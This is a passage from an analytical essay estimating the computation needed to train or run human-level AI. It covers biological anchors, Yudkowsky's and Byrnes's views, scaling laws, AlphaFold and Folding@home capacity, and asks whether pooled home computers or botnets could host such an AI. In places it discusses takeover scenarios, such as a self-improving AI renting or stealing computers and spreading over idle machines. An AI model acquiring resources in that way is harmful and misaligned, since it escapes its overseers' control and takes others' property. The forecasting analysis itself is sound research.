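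Moravec thought computing power set the pace of AI, but he did not think it was all AI needed. Neither did the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts relied heavily on hardware trends. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". Kurzweil expected researchers to get that software by studying the brain. Machine learning offers another way, which is to produce it by training on data using computation, so we can ask how much computation that would take.

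One way to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level AI is to add up the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. With Moravec's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the total is 10²³, and with Bostrom's 10¹⁷ it is 10²⁶. But a newborn's brain already has a design that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer who lacks that design may need more computation to repeat part of evolution's search for it.

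### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this uncertainty in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of that year, to train a model that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains her answers, the "biological anchors", which interpret the training of a human brain in different ways:

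| Anchor | What it counts | Median, in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's work from birth to 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
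| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra gave the neural network anchors most of the weight in her forecast. They assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain for the same amount of experience and has as many parameters as networks of that size usually have. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimated how many from the behavior of existing networks. She then had to decide how long one example lasts, which she called the "horizon". If the trainer can tell within a second whether a change improved the model, an example is short and takes little computation. If the model is learning to run a company, finding out may take months of experience.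 The horizon is measured by the time a human would take to have the same experience. It ranges from one second to 10⁹ seconds and was the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as one enormous search. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm.

Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds gives a lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's account instead starts from about 10²⁷, which would fit a brain of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and ends with a median of 10²⁸. Cotra thought a simple lifetime total was too low because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Anyone asking whether AI has passed the lifetime anchor therefore has to specify either the plain product or her adjusted median, which is ten thousand times larger.

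### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method, including Moravec's earlier use of brain estimates to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He argued mainly by analogy with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about how either of them uses it.

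Yudkowsky named some of the differences between brains and processors. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in the time it takes to recognize a face must finish within about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A processor can carry out billions of steps one after another and use them to imitate slow parallel work, but slow parallel parts cannot in general imitate a long sequence of steps. Yudkowsky concluded that a builder who really understood intelligence could make a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations a second than the brain uses. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires, and thought it would be bizarre if its software were close to perfect.

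On this view, the computation needed for AI falls as people learn more about how to build it. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they cannot graph that knowledge or how much hardware each level of it would require. So they cannot tell when the falling requirement will meet the rising supply.

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes a good argument that competent engineers should manage with about as much computation as evolution needed to produce general intelligence, since evolution has no foresight. This makes the brain a rough ceiling on what AI needs, even if brains and computers work differently. Carlsmith similarly used his figures as evidence that certain speeds are enough, not that they are the minimum. Yudkowsky replied that by the same reasoning, existing supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. His reply shows that having enough hardware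 for a task does not guarantee that anyone can write the program in time, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is too low.

His objection also weakens the claim that hardware falls short. If better knowledge keeps reducing the computing power needed, a computer slower than a brain might still run a mind as capable as a human one, and the hardware that looked hopeless in 2002 might look adequate to someone who knew more.

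*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the forecast with later events. By February 2026, Alexander had not seen a change of method as large as the one he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. AI had improved roughly in line with the computation behind it, as Cotra had assumed, but so much faster than she had expected that her median date of about 2050 no longer looked plausible. Alexander attributed most of the error to the forecast's assumptions about how fast algorithms improve. He said Yudkowsky had been right that the date was too late.

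### How real training runs compare

As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Unknown runs may well be larger, because developers often don't publish the details. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

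These runs have passed the plain lifetime totals one by one. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, as much as a brain performs in 32 years by Moravec's estimate. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the 32-year total by Bostrom's higher estimate. Grok 4's run used as much computation as a brain would in 32 years at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a rate above the range that Carlsmith found plausible from the brain's mechanisms.

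Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor is 20 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run, for the short-horizon anchor 200,000 times, and for the evolution anchor 200 trillion times. But she stated these medians for the methods of 2020, which have since improved. If training became three times as efficient every year, a rate that Alexander cites, five years of progress would make Grok 4's run equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than the adjusted lifetime anchor but only about 1/800 of the short-horizon anchor.

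People disagree about whether present systems are generally intelligent, partly because they define the term differently. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet invented artificial general intelligence, although he thought AIs could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. If present systems do qualify, the anchors from 10³² upward were much too high, and if they don't, a human lifetime of computation was not enough, at least with the methods and data developers used.

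The compute used in the largest training run is also a poor threshold for a powerful AI. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a better-designed run might get the same result with less compute.

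The final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but that only about a tenth of that went to final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A group that had to discover its own methods would need to pay for similar work, but one that copied known methods could skip most of it.

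### A million home computers in 2002

These figures can be used to estimate what Bradbury's scenario would have required. One million home computers, the number he used for Kazaa, would together run at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if each did the 2 billion operations a second that Leitl mentioned. That is about 28 times SETI@home's average speed in September 2001, and amounts to about 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The estimate counts each operation as one FLOP and assumes that nothing is lost to slow connections, waiting for memory or owners who switch off. The last column below uses the 100 million computers that Clemmensen thought were open to takeover. Epoch AI puts the training compute of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

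| Training run | Computation, in FLOP | One million computers | 100 million computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10²³ | 1.6 years | 6 days |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 years | 5 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8,000 years | 80 years |

Even Clemmensen's 100 million machines would need most of a human lifetime to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. If they lost a factor of a hundred to overhead, as Leitl feared for programs bred by mutation, they would need 8,000 years. The shortfall is less clear for GPT-3. A million ordinary computers in 2002 could have done the arithmetic for training it in under two years, but processor speed was not the only obstacle. The methods did not exist, and home internet connections were far too slow for the machines to exchange results as ordinary training requires.

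The answer for running a finished mind differs from the answer for training one. It depends on how much computation a brain performs, which neuroscientists have not settled. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second makes the million computers equal to 20 brains. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ makes them equal to a fiftieth of one, so a mind that needed that much would take 50 days to do a day's thinking.

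Memory makes the optimistic figure harder to reach. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. One brain spread over a million computers would take 100 megabytes on each, which a new PC of 2002 could spare. Twenty separate brains would take 2 gigabytes on each, and few home computers had that much. By Izhikevich's figure of 10,000 terabytes, a single brain would take 10 gigabytes on each machine.

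The claim that hardware fell far short is therefore strong for training a model as large as today's largest from scratch on the home computers of 2002. It doesn't extend to every later pool, since home computers have become much faster and better methods reduce the computation a given model needs. It is much weaker against Bradbury's original warning, which concerned AI code that somebody had already written. That code would have had to run and improve itself on those machines, but creating it would not have required 8,000 years of their computing time.

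## The view that ideas matter more, and the reply from scale

Bradbury took the AI code as given in his warning, but Atkins thought writing it was the hard part. In the message that Leitl answered in January 2002, she compared the progress curves that people on the Extropians list cared about and called the software curve "the nearest to flat", judging by real advances and the production of good tools.

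In April she applied this to home computers. Leitl had complained that nobody was moving toward operating systems that were safe by design, or toward sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. Atkins answered that the effort was wasted if its purpose was to stop a superintelligence from evolving spontaneously on idle computers, because that could not happen. Leitl didn't expect it to either, but they disagreed about how much someone deliberately building one could do with the machines.

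Atkins was giving an impression and had no measurements. If training methods have become three times as efficient every year, the rate Alexander cites, then the curve for AI software has lately been steep. That doesn't refute Atkins's claim about the bottleneck, because software can improve quickly and still be what AI lacks most.

### Evidence from the evolution of the brain

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked to human evolution for evidence of how much intelligence a mind gains from more hardware and how much from better algorithms. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. If size explained the difference in intelligence, enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold would have produced a human, and natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. The change took about five million years, so Yudkowsky credited most of the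 gain in intelligence to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information.

Yudkowsky then asked why the brain grew. It uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking brought little advantage, selection would favor a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total because each dollar buys more light.

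Although Yudkowsky thought that the story of AI had mostly been about software, he conceded that hardware and ideas raise each other's value. His example is an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%. A $10 million company would gain about $100,000 and should refuse it, while a $1 billion company would gain about $10 million. In the same way, a better algorithm is worth more on a larger computer. On a very weak computer, early versions of a good algorithm may perform so badly that nobody bothers to improve them.

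He concluded that intelligence can rise a long way without exponential growth in hardware, since our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger. He expected a self-improving AI to work on its own code first, because code changes bring results so quickly. By his comparison, an investment that multiplies by 1.001 every hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year. Renting or stealing computers takes longer than editing code but much less time than building chip factories.

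Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evidence is thin. It comes from one line of descent, and difficult childbirth may have kept heads small even if larger brains would have been useful. He also discussed the possibility that humans outdid chimpanzees mainly because humans are more numerous and can talk to each other. No single brain invented nuclear weapons, for example. If numbers and communication explain most of the human advantage, brain algorithms explain less of it, and the human record looks more like Bradbury's picture of many linked machines. Yudkowsky considered the reply that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra.

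As in *Hard takeoff*, he accepted that vastly more computing power alone might set off runaway progress in a design that could already improve itself, but he saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

### A human-level mind on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI safe, takes the case for ideas much further. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people had known how to build such an AI for about three years and had spent that time making it efficient. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC of 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

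Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, with 1 to 100 FLOP allowed for each. Byrnes thought 10¹⁴ signals a second was the most the evidence supported and that one FLOP per signal was enough, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The PC's graphics chip, an Nvidia RTX 4090, reaches 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is slightly less, but Byrnes considered 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could use it directly instead of imitating neurons. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that faithfully reproduced the console's circuits had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, while looser imitations had run the same games well on 1990s PCs. He guessed that the shortcut might reduce the computing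 power needed for the brain by a factor of about 100, but said he was giving no justification for that number.

Byrnes also answered Leitl's objection about memory. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this could be compressed into 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that about 100 times a second. Moravec had allowed one byte per synapse, which gives a total ten thousand times larger than Byrnes's.

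In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorized at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the PC, but he did not change his probabilities. If, as he argued, people don't use most of what they know at any given moment, a program might manage with slower storage.

Byrnes thought the most likely mistake was that researchers would miss some principle by which the brain saves computation and make up for it with brute force. It also matters a great deal which estimate of the brain's computation is used. If Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second is right, one mind needs about 1,200 RTX 4090s, and a pool of home computers becomes useful again, provided its connections are fast enough.

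The argument so far concerns running a trained AI. For training, Byrnes again reasoned from humans. By the time a newborn has become a competent engineer at age 20, their brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it then does in a year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If the ratio for a brain-like AI is closer to 20, anyone with the hardware to run it could also train it.

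Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicted that a new kind of AI would learn to found and run large companies with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. He based this on GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At full speed, an RTX 4090 would need seven and a half years for that, and ten H100s would need a little over three weeks. Byrnes guessed that training on one consumer chip might take many months, which implies an even smaller total, but he expected researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

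Byrnes bases his view mainly on the cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, starting from random connections. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with essentially the same brain design as their ancestors invented farming, science and rockets, none of which those ancestors needed on the savanna. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate with enormous computation and engineering. To the objection that somebody would have found this core by now, he replies that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

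If Byrnes is right, the machines Bradbury worried about were powerful enough. A million home computers of 2002 could have done 2 × 10²² FLOP in about four months, leaving aside their slow connections and small memories. Today, a group that knew the algorithm would hardly need them, because it could rent ten chips instead. Scattered computers would matter mainly after someone had built a human-level AI. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of them, which would be an enormous hardware overhang.

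A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepted that a very different method might appear but doubted that it would arrive complete. Researchers would first have a crude version that needed far more computation, and whoever could run it on a huge cluster would get the first useful results. The commenter expected such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter added that language models also took years of work, even though their core is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide.

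This objection is persuasive because it doesn't depend on language models being the right approach. The cortex shows that an efficient method of learning exists, but we can't infer much from it about whether researchers will find that method before a wasteful one. A wasteful method would favor the people with the most hardware.

Another question is how large the missing idea has to be. The 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. An AI that shared every discovery up to 2017 with today's models would differ from them much less than one that shared only those up to 1967. Byrnes expects a large departure in roughly 5 to 25 years.

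The longest gap in that list, from 1967 to 2010, is hard to explain if ideas matter more than computing power, because multi-layer networks existed throughout that period while computers became vastly more powerful.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, generalized from such histories in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years the most successful methods were general ones that could use more and more computation. In his account, researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and a breakthrough came from people who had relied on computation instead.

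Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. A researcher's computing power barely changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that cannot.

He gives four cases:

- In chess, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed.
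- In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on using human knowledge to avoid search. Programs succeeded about 20 years after chess, when they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
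- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes that people had specified in advance. Modern neural networks learn what to look for and perform much better.

Sutton's cases are strong because they cover quite different tasks and the losing side often had more researchers and expertise, but he chose them himself. Chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. Someone running a company can't replay its history and gets slow, ambiguous feedback, so it is less obvious that search and learning scale as well there.

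Sutton's argument also gives ideas a large role. Somebody had to invent the learning methods, and even the vision networks he praises have a built-in assumption, convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. He opposes building in the contents of a mind, which he considers hopelessly complex. He wants researchers to build in only the methods a machine needs to discover those contents itself.

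Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be such a method. He and Sutton therefore both favor a general learning algorithm, but they disagree about how much computation a good one needs. Leitl's plan to breed an AI on home computers also fits Sutton's advice, since it replaced human design with large-scale search.

### What scaling laws measure

Sutton's evidence is historical. For language models, researchers have measured the benefit of scale directly by training many networks of different sizes and recording the loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks as a power of model size, data or computation. A common version treats parameters and data separately:

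L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to their results.

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end. A/Nᵅ is the error from having too few parameters. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes it as the error from approximating the ideal process with a network of limited size. B/Dᵝ is the error from training on too little text.

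Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that E is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.1. Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2⁻⁰·³, or about 0.81, and lowers the loss to 2.06. Even infinitely many parameters could not bring it below 1.9, because the term for limited data would remain. The developer does better by increasing both. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data requires 100 times the computation. Each term then falls by half, and the loss reaches 1.9.

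So a hundredfold increase in computation removes half of the avoidable error, and the next hundredfold increase removes half of what is left. This appeals to developers because it is predictable, so they can estimate the benefit of a large run before paying for it, even though the improvement seems small for the computation required. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas without a floor, in which the loss could in principle fall to zero. The two kinds of formula can agree closely over the tested range and still differ greatly far beyond it.

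Scaling laws are good evidence that computation improves language models, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, for two reasons. First, each law is fitted to one kind of network and one kind of data. Byrnes points out that Kaplan and colleagues found different curves for transformers and for an older design, the LSTM, so a new idea can change how much a given amount of computation achieves. Second, the laws predict loss, which is only indirectly linked to ability. Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text and will hit a ceiling at what people already know, however small the loss becomes.

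Neither Sutton's argument nor the scaling laws specifically favor scattered computers. Deep Blue, the chess program of 1997, ran on special hardware. The formula for training compute, 6ND, applies when all the operations go into the same model, which may not be possible for machines on slow links. A pool of home computers also adds processing power without adding much text. Once data becomes the main limit, the pool's owner has to reuse text, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

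### The case of protein folding

Protein research allows a more concrete comparison, because a very large pool of home computers and a small cluster of AI chips have both worked on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate the movement of a protein's atoms step by step. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presents AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the final shape directly.

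Since 1994, researchers have tested such predictions in a regular competition called CASP. The organizers give them the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories are still measuring. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, one group of competitors worked from similar proteins with known shapes and another from physical and chemical principles. Accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and the hard cases remained unsolved. Computers became far more powerful in those years, so extra hardware was not enough for the methods then in use. Large gains came with deep learning in 2018 and especially in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 beat the other entrants by a wide margin.

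DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, about a week for the main run and four more days for fine-tuning. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s, so the computation comes to roughly this:

- Peak speed: 64 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Time: 11 days, or 950,000 seconds
- Total at full speed: 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Total at 40% utilization: 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

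Folding@home passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020. At that speed it would do 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 50 minutes, and the higher total in about two hours. It had more than 4,000 graphics chips for each chip in DeepMind's cluster. A shortage of raw computing power therefore cannot explain why nobody had trained such a model on volunteers' computers. Researchers lacked the method and a way to train one network across so many slow links.

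The comparison has limits. Folding@home simulated how proteins move and change, which a single predicted structure does not show, and was not competing to predict final shapes. The 11 days also leave out all the experiments DeepMind ran to arrive at its design. The two projects also used different kinds of arithmetic, since TPUs save effort by using less precise numbers than a physical simulation generally needs.

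AlphaFold 2 also depended on decades of laboratory work. It learned from protein structures that biologists had measured one by one, with techniques that *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling* describes as slow and costly. For each new protein, it also compares the sequences of related proteins, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably lie close to each other in the folded chain. The same chips and network could not have produced the result without those data.

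AlphaFold 2 did not completely solve protein structure prediction. *Peptide Property Prediction for Mass Spectrometry Using AI* notes that the 2020 competition judged predictions against protein crystals, and that the program failed on some targets. Short, flexible chains are harder to predict because their shape can vary with temperature and acidity.

Both sides can cite this case. A network that learned from data beat programs built on human knowledge of physics and chemistry, as Sutton would expect, and its design drew on the transformer, which came from work on language. But it used a modest amount of computation, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's, and its designers drew carefully on what biologists knew about evolution. It succeeded through a better method and good data, though no one had tried the same task with much more computing power.

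Once DeepMind had trained AlphaFold, scattered machines could have helped run it. According to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*, a public database held more than 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold by 2024. Each protein's prediction is independent of the others, so volunteers with suitable graphics chips and access to the sequence data could have divided the work among themselves.

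## How much computing power could be gathered from scattered machines

How much a pool of scattered machines could add to AI depends first on its size, and the best evidence on size comes from Folding@home. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls it the largest collaborative computing project to date. Folding@home had about 30,000 devices at the start of 2020. Then its scientists announced that they were simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus, and the project gained more than 400,000 devices within two weeks. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that it had over a million devices after less than three months. They suggest that people were glad to do something useful when they felt helpless.

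Many of the newcomers owned gaming computers. According to NVIDIA's *Folding@Home Crowdsources GPU-accelerated exaFLOP Supercomputer for COVID-19 Research*, nearly 400,000 gamers lent their graphics chips in a couple of days. TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* (2020) reported in April that researchers were scrambling to create enough simulations for all these machines. Few other projects could expect such a response, because Folding@home had a cause that almost everyone cared about and had been running for nearly 20 years.

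### Why the published speeds differ

The speeds published for spring 2020 range from about 1 to 2.43 exaFLOP/s. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nobody measured these speeds directly. Volunteers' machines may go days without contacting the project's servers, so Zimmerman and colleagues counted the chips that took part during a three-day window and multiplied by an assumed speed for each:

- Graphics chips: 280,000 × 3.53 teraFLOP/s = 0.99 exaFLOP/s
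- Processor cores: 4.8 million × 0.0127 teraFLOP/s = 0.06 exaFLOP/s

The sum is 1.05 exaFLOP/s. They published 1.01, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the counts.

The 3.53 teraFLOP/s is an "x86-equivalent" speed, named after the family of processors in most personal computers. According to Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a graphics chip can calculate an exponential in one operation of its own (a "native" FLOP), while an x86 processor needs about 20, so the x86-equivalent method counts that one operation as 20. Additions and multiplications, which make up most of the program, count once under either method, so the conversion only about doubles the total.

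This is a reasonable way to compare computers that simulate proteins, but it overstates the network's usefulness for AI, because training consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Zimmerman and colleagues give the native speed of each graphics chip as 1.672 teraFLOP/s. With that figure, the peak falls to 0.53 exaFLOP/s.

The higher published speeds come mainly from counting more machines. Folding@home's statistics for 25 March 2020 list 435,563 graphics chips and 4.63 million processor cores, with a combined speed of 0.77 exaFLOP/s native or 1.55 x86-equivalent (Shilov, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, 2020). Multiplying these counts by the speeds that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed gives nearly the same total speeds. But Folding@home's website counted any machine that had returned work in the past 50 days, so a computer whose owner tried the program once in February was still included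 in late March.

Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes the project's announcement of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s on 13 April, and Folding@home now gives the figure as 2.43. Reaching that speed would take about 670,000 graphics chips at 3.53 teraFLOP/s each, more than twice as many as Zimmerman and colleagues found at the peak. Even their three-day count includes computers that ran for only one evening.

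The assumed speed per chip, on the other hand, is probably too low. Zimmerman and colleagues chose it to be cautious and note that a GTX 980, a gaming chip from 2014, can reach 5 native teraFLOP/s. If every volunteer's chip had been that fast, the 280,000 chips together would have reached 1.4 exaFLOP/s. The network's peak native speed was therefore probably between 0.5 and 1.4 exaFLOP/s, and lower whenever many of the counted machines were off.

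Folding@home also says that it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. The comparison is less impressive for AI. Summit, the fastest supercomputer of the time, had about 27,000 NVIDIA chips and sustained around 150 petaFLOP/s on the standard test. NVIDIA reports 445 petaFLOP/s for Summit on a test that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI, which is not far below the volunteers' 530 petaFLOP/s, although some of the volunteers' chips could also have gained speed from less precise arithmetic.

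### After the surge

Most of the volunteers left. On 31 October 2025 the project's statistics showed 12.9 native petaFLOP/s, or 24.8 x86-equivalent, about 1% of the April 2020 figure. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* gives 98.7 petaFLOP/s for the beginning of March 2020, before most of the newcomers arrived. The 2025 x86-equivalent figure is only a quarter of that. The March figure is probably x86-equivalent too, since 30,000 graphics chips at 3.53 teraFLOP/s would total 106 petaFLOP/s.

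In *Historical TFLOPS stats* (2025), a discussion on the project's forum, one participant estimated that the number of active users had mostly stayed between 8,000 and 12,000 since the pandemic surge ended. The statistics site he used counted anyone who completed one work unit a week as active, and many of these users had old hardware. Another participant blamed electricity bills, saying that people left once the first ones arrived. These are volunteers' impressions, but a graphics chip that draws 200 watts day and night does use about 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $350 at 20 cents each.

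A volunteer pool can grow very quickly and shrink again before a long computation ends. Folding@home can tolerate these losses because its server sends unfinished work to another volunteer. A person training a large model on such a pool would need a similar safeguard, and would also need enough computer owners to keep paying for electricity for months.

### What the surge could have trained

Epoch AI converts Folding@home's peak into a training run by supposing that the whole network worked on one model for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about as much computation as GPT-4 took, and roughly a twenty-fourth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4. The lower speeds give smaller runs, and so does a utilization of 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range for large training runs:

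| Speed assumed for Folding@home | FLOP in 100 days | At 30% utilization | Grok 4's run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 exaFLOP/s (website, April 2020) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times |
| 1.01 exaFLOP/s (three-day count) | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 190 times |
| 0.53 exaFLOP/s (three-day count, native) | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 360 times |

The last column uses the 30% figures. These may be too low, because utilization is a share of peak speed and the project's assumed speeds are already below the peak of newer chips. But home connections are much slower than those in a data center, so the figures may also be too high.

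An H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Folding@home's highest published speed therefore equals only about 2,400 H100s, and its native speed in October 2025 equals 13. In 100 days at full speed, 13 H100s would do about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while Grok 4's training run used about 4,500 times as much.

A similar surge would supply more computing power today because gaming chips have improved. Byrnes's estimate uses the RTX 4090, a 2022 chip that reaches 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If 280,000 people each lent one, they would supply 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equivalent to 23,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, 100 days would yield 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's training run. But the RTX 4090 was the top of its range, and the average volunteer would have a slower chip.

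### Ordinary computers and gaming chips

Bradbury and Leitl were also thinking of computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. A network of such machines, called a botnet, can be very large and still supply little computation for AI. At Folding@home's peak, by the cautious count, the 4.8 million processor cores supplied only 6% of the speed, and graphics chips supplied the rest.

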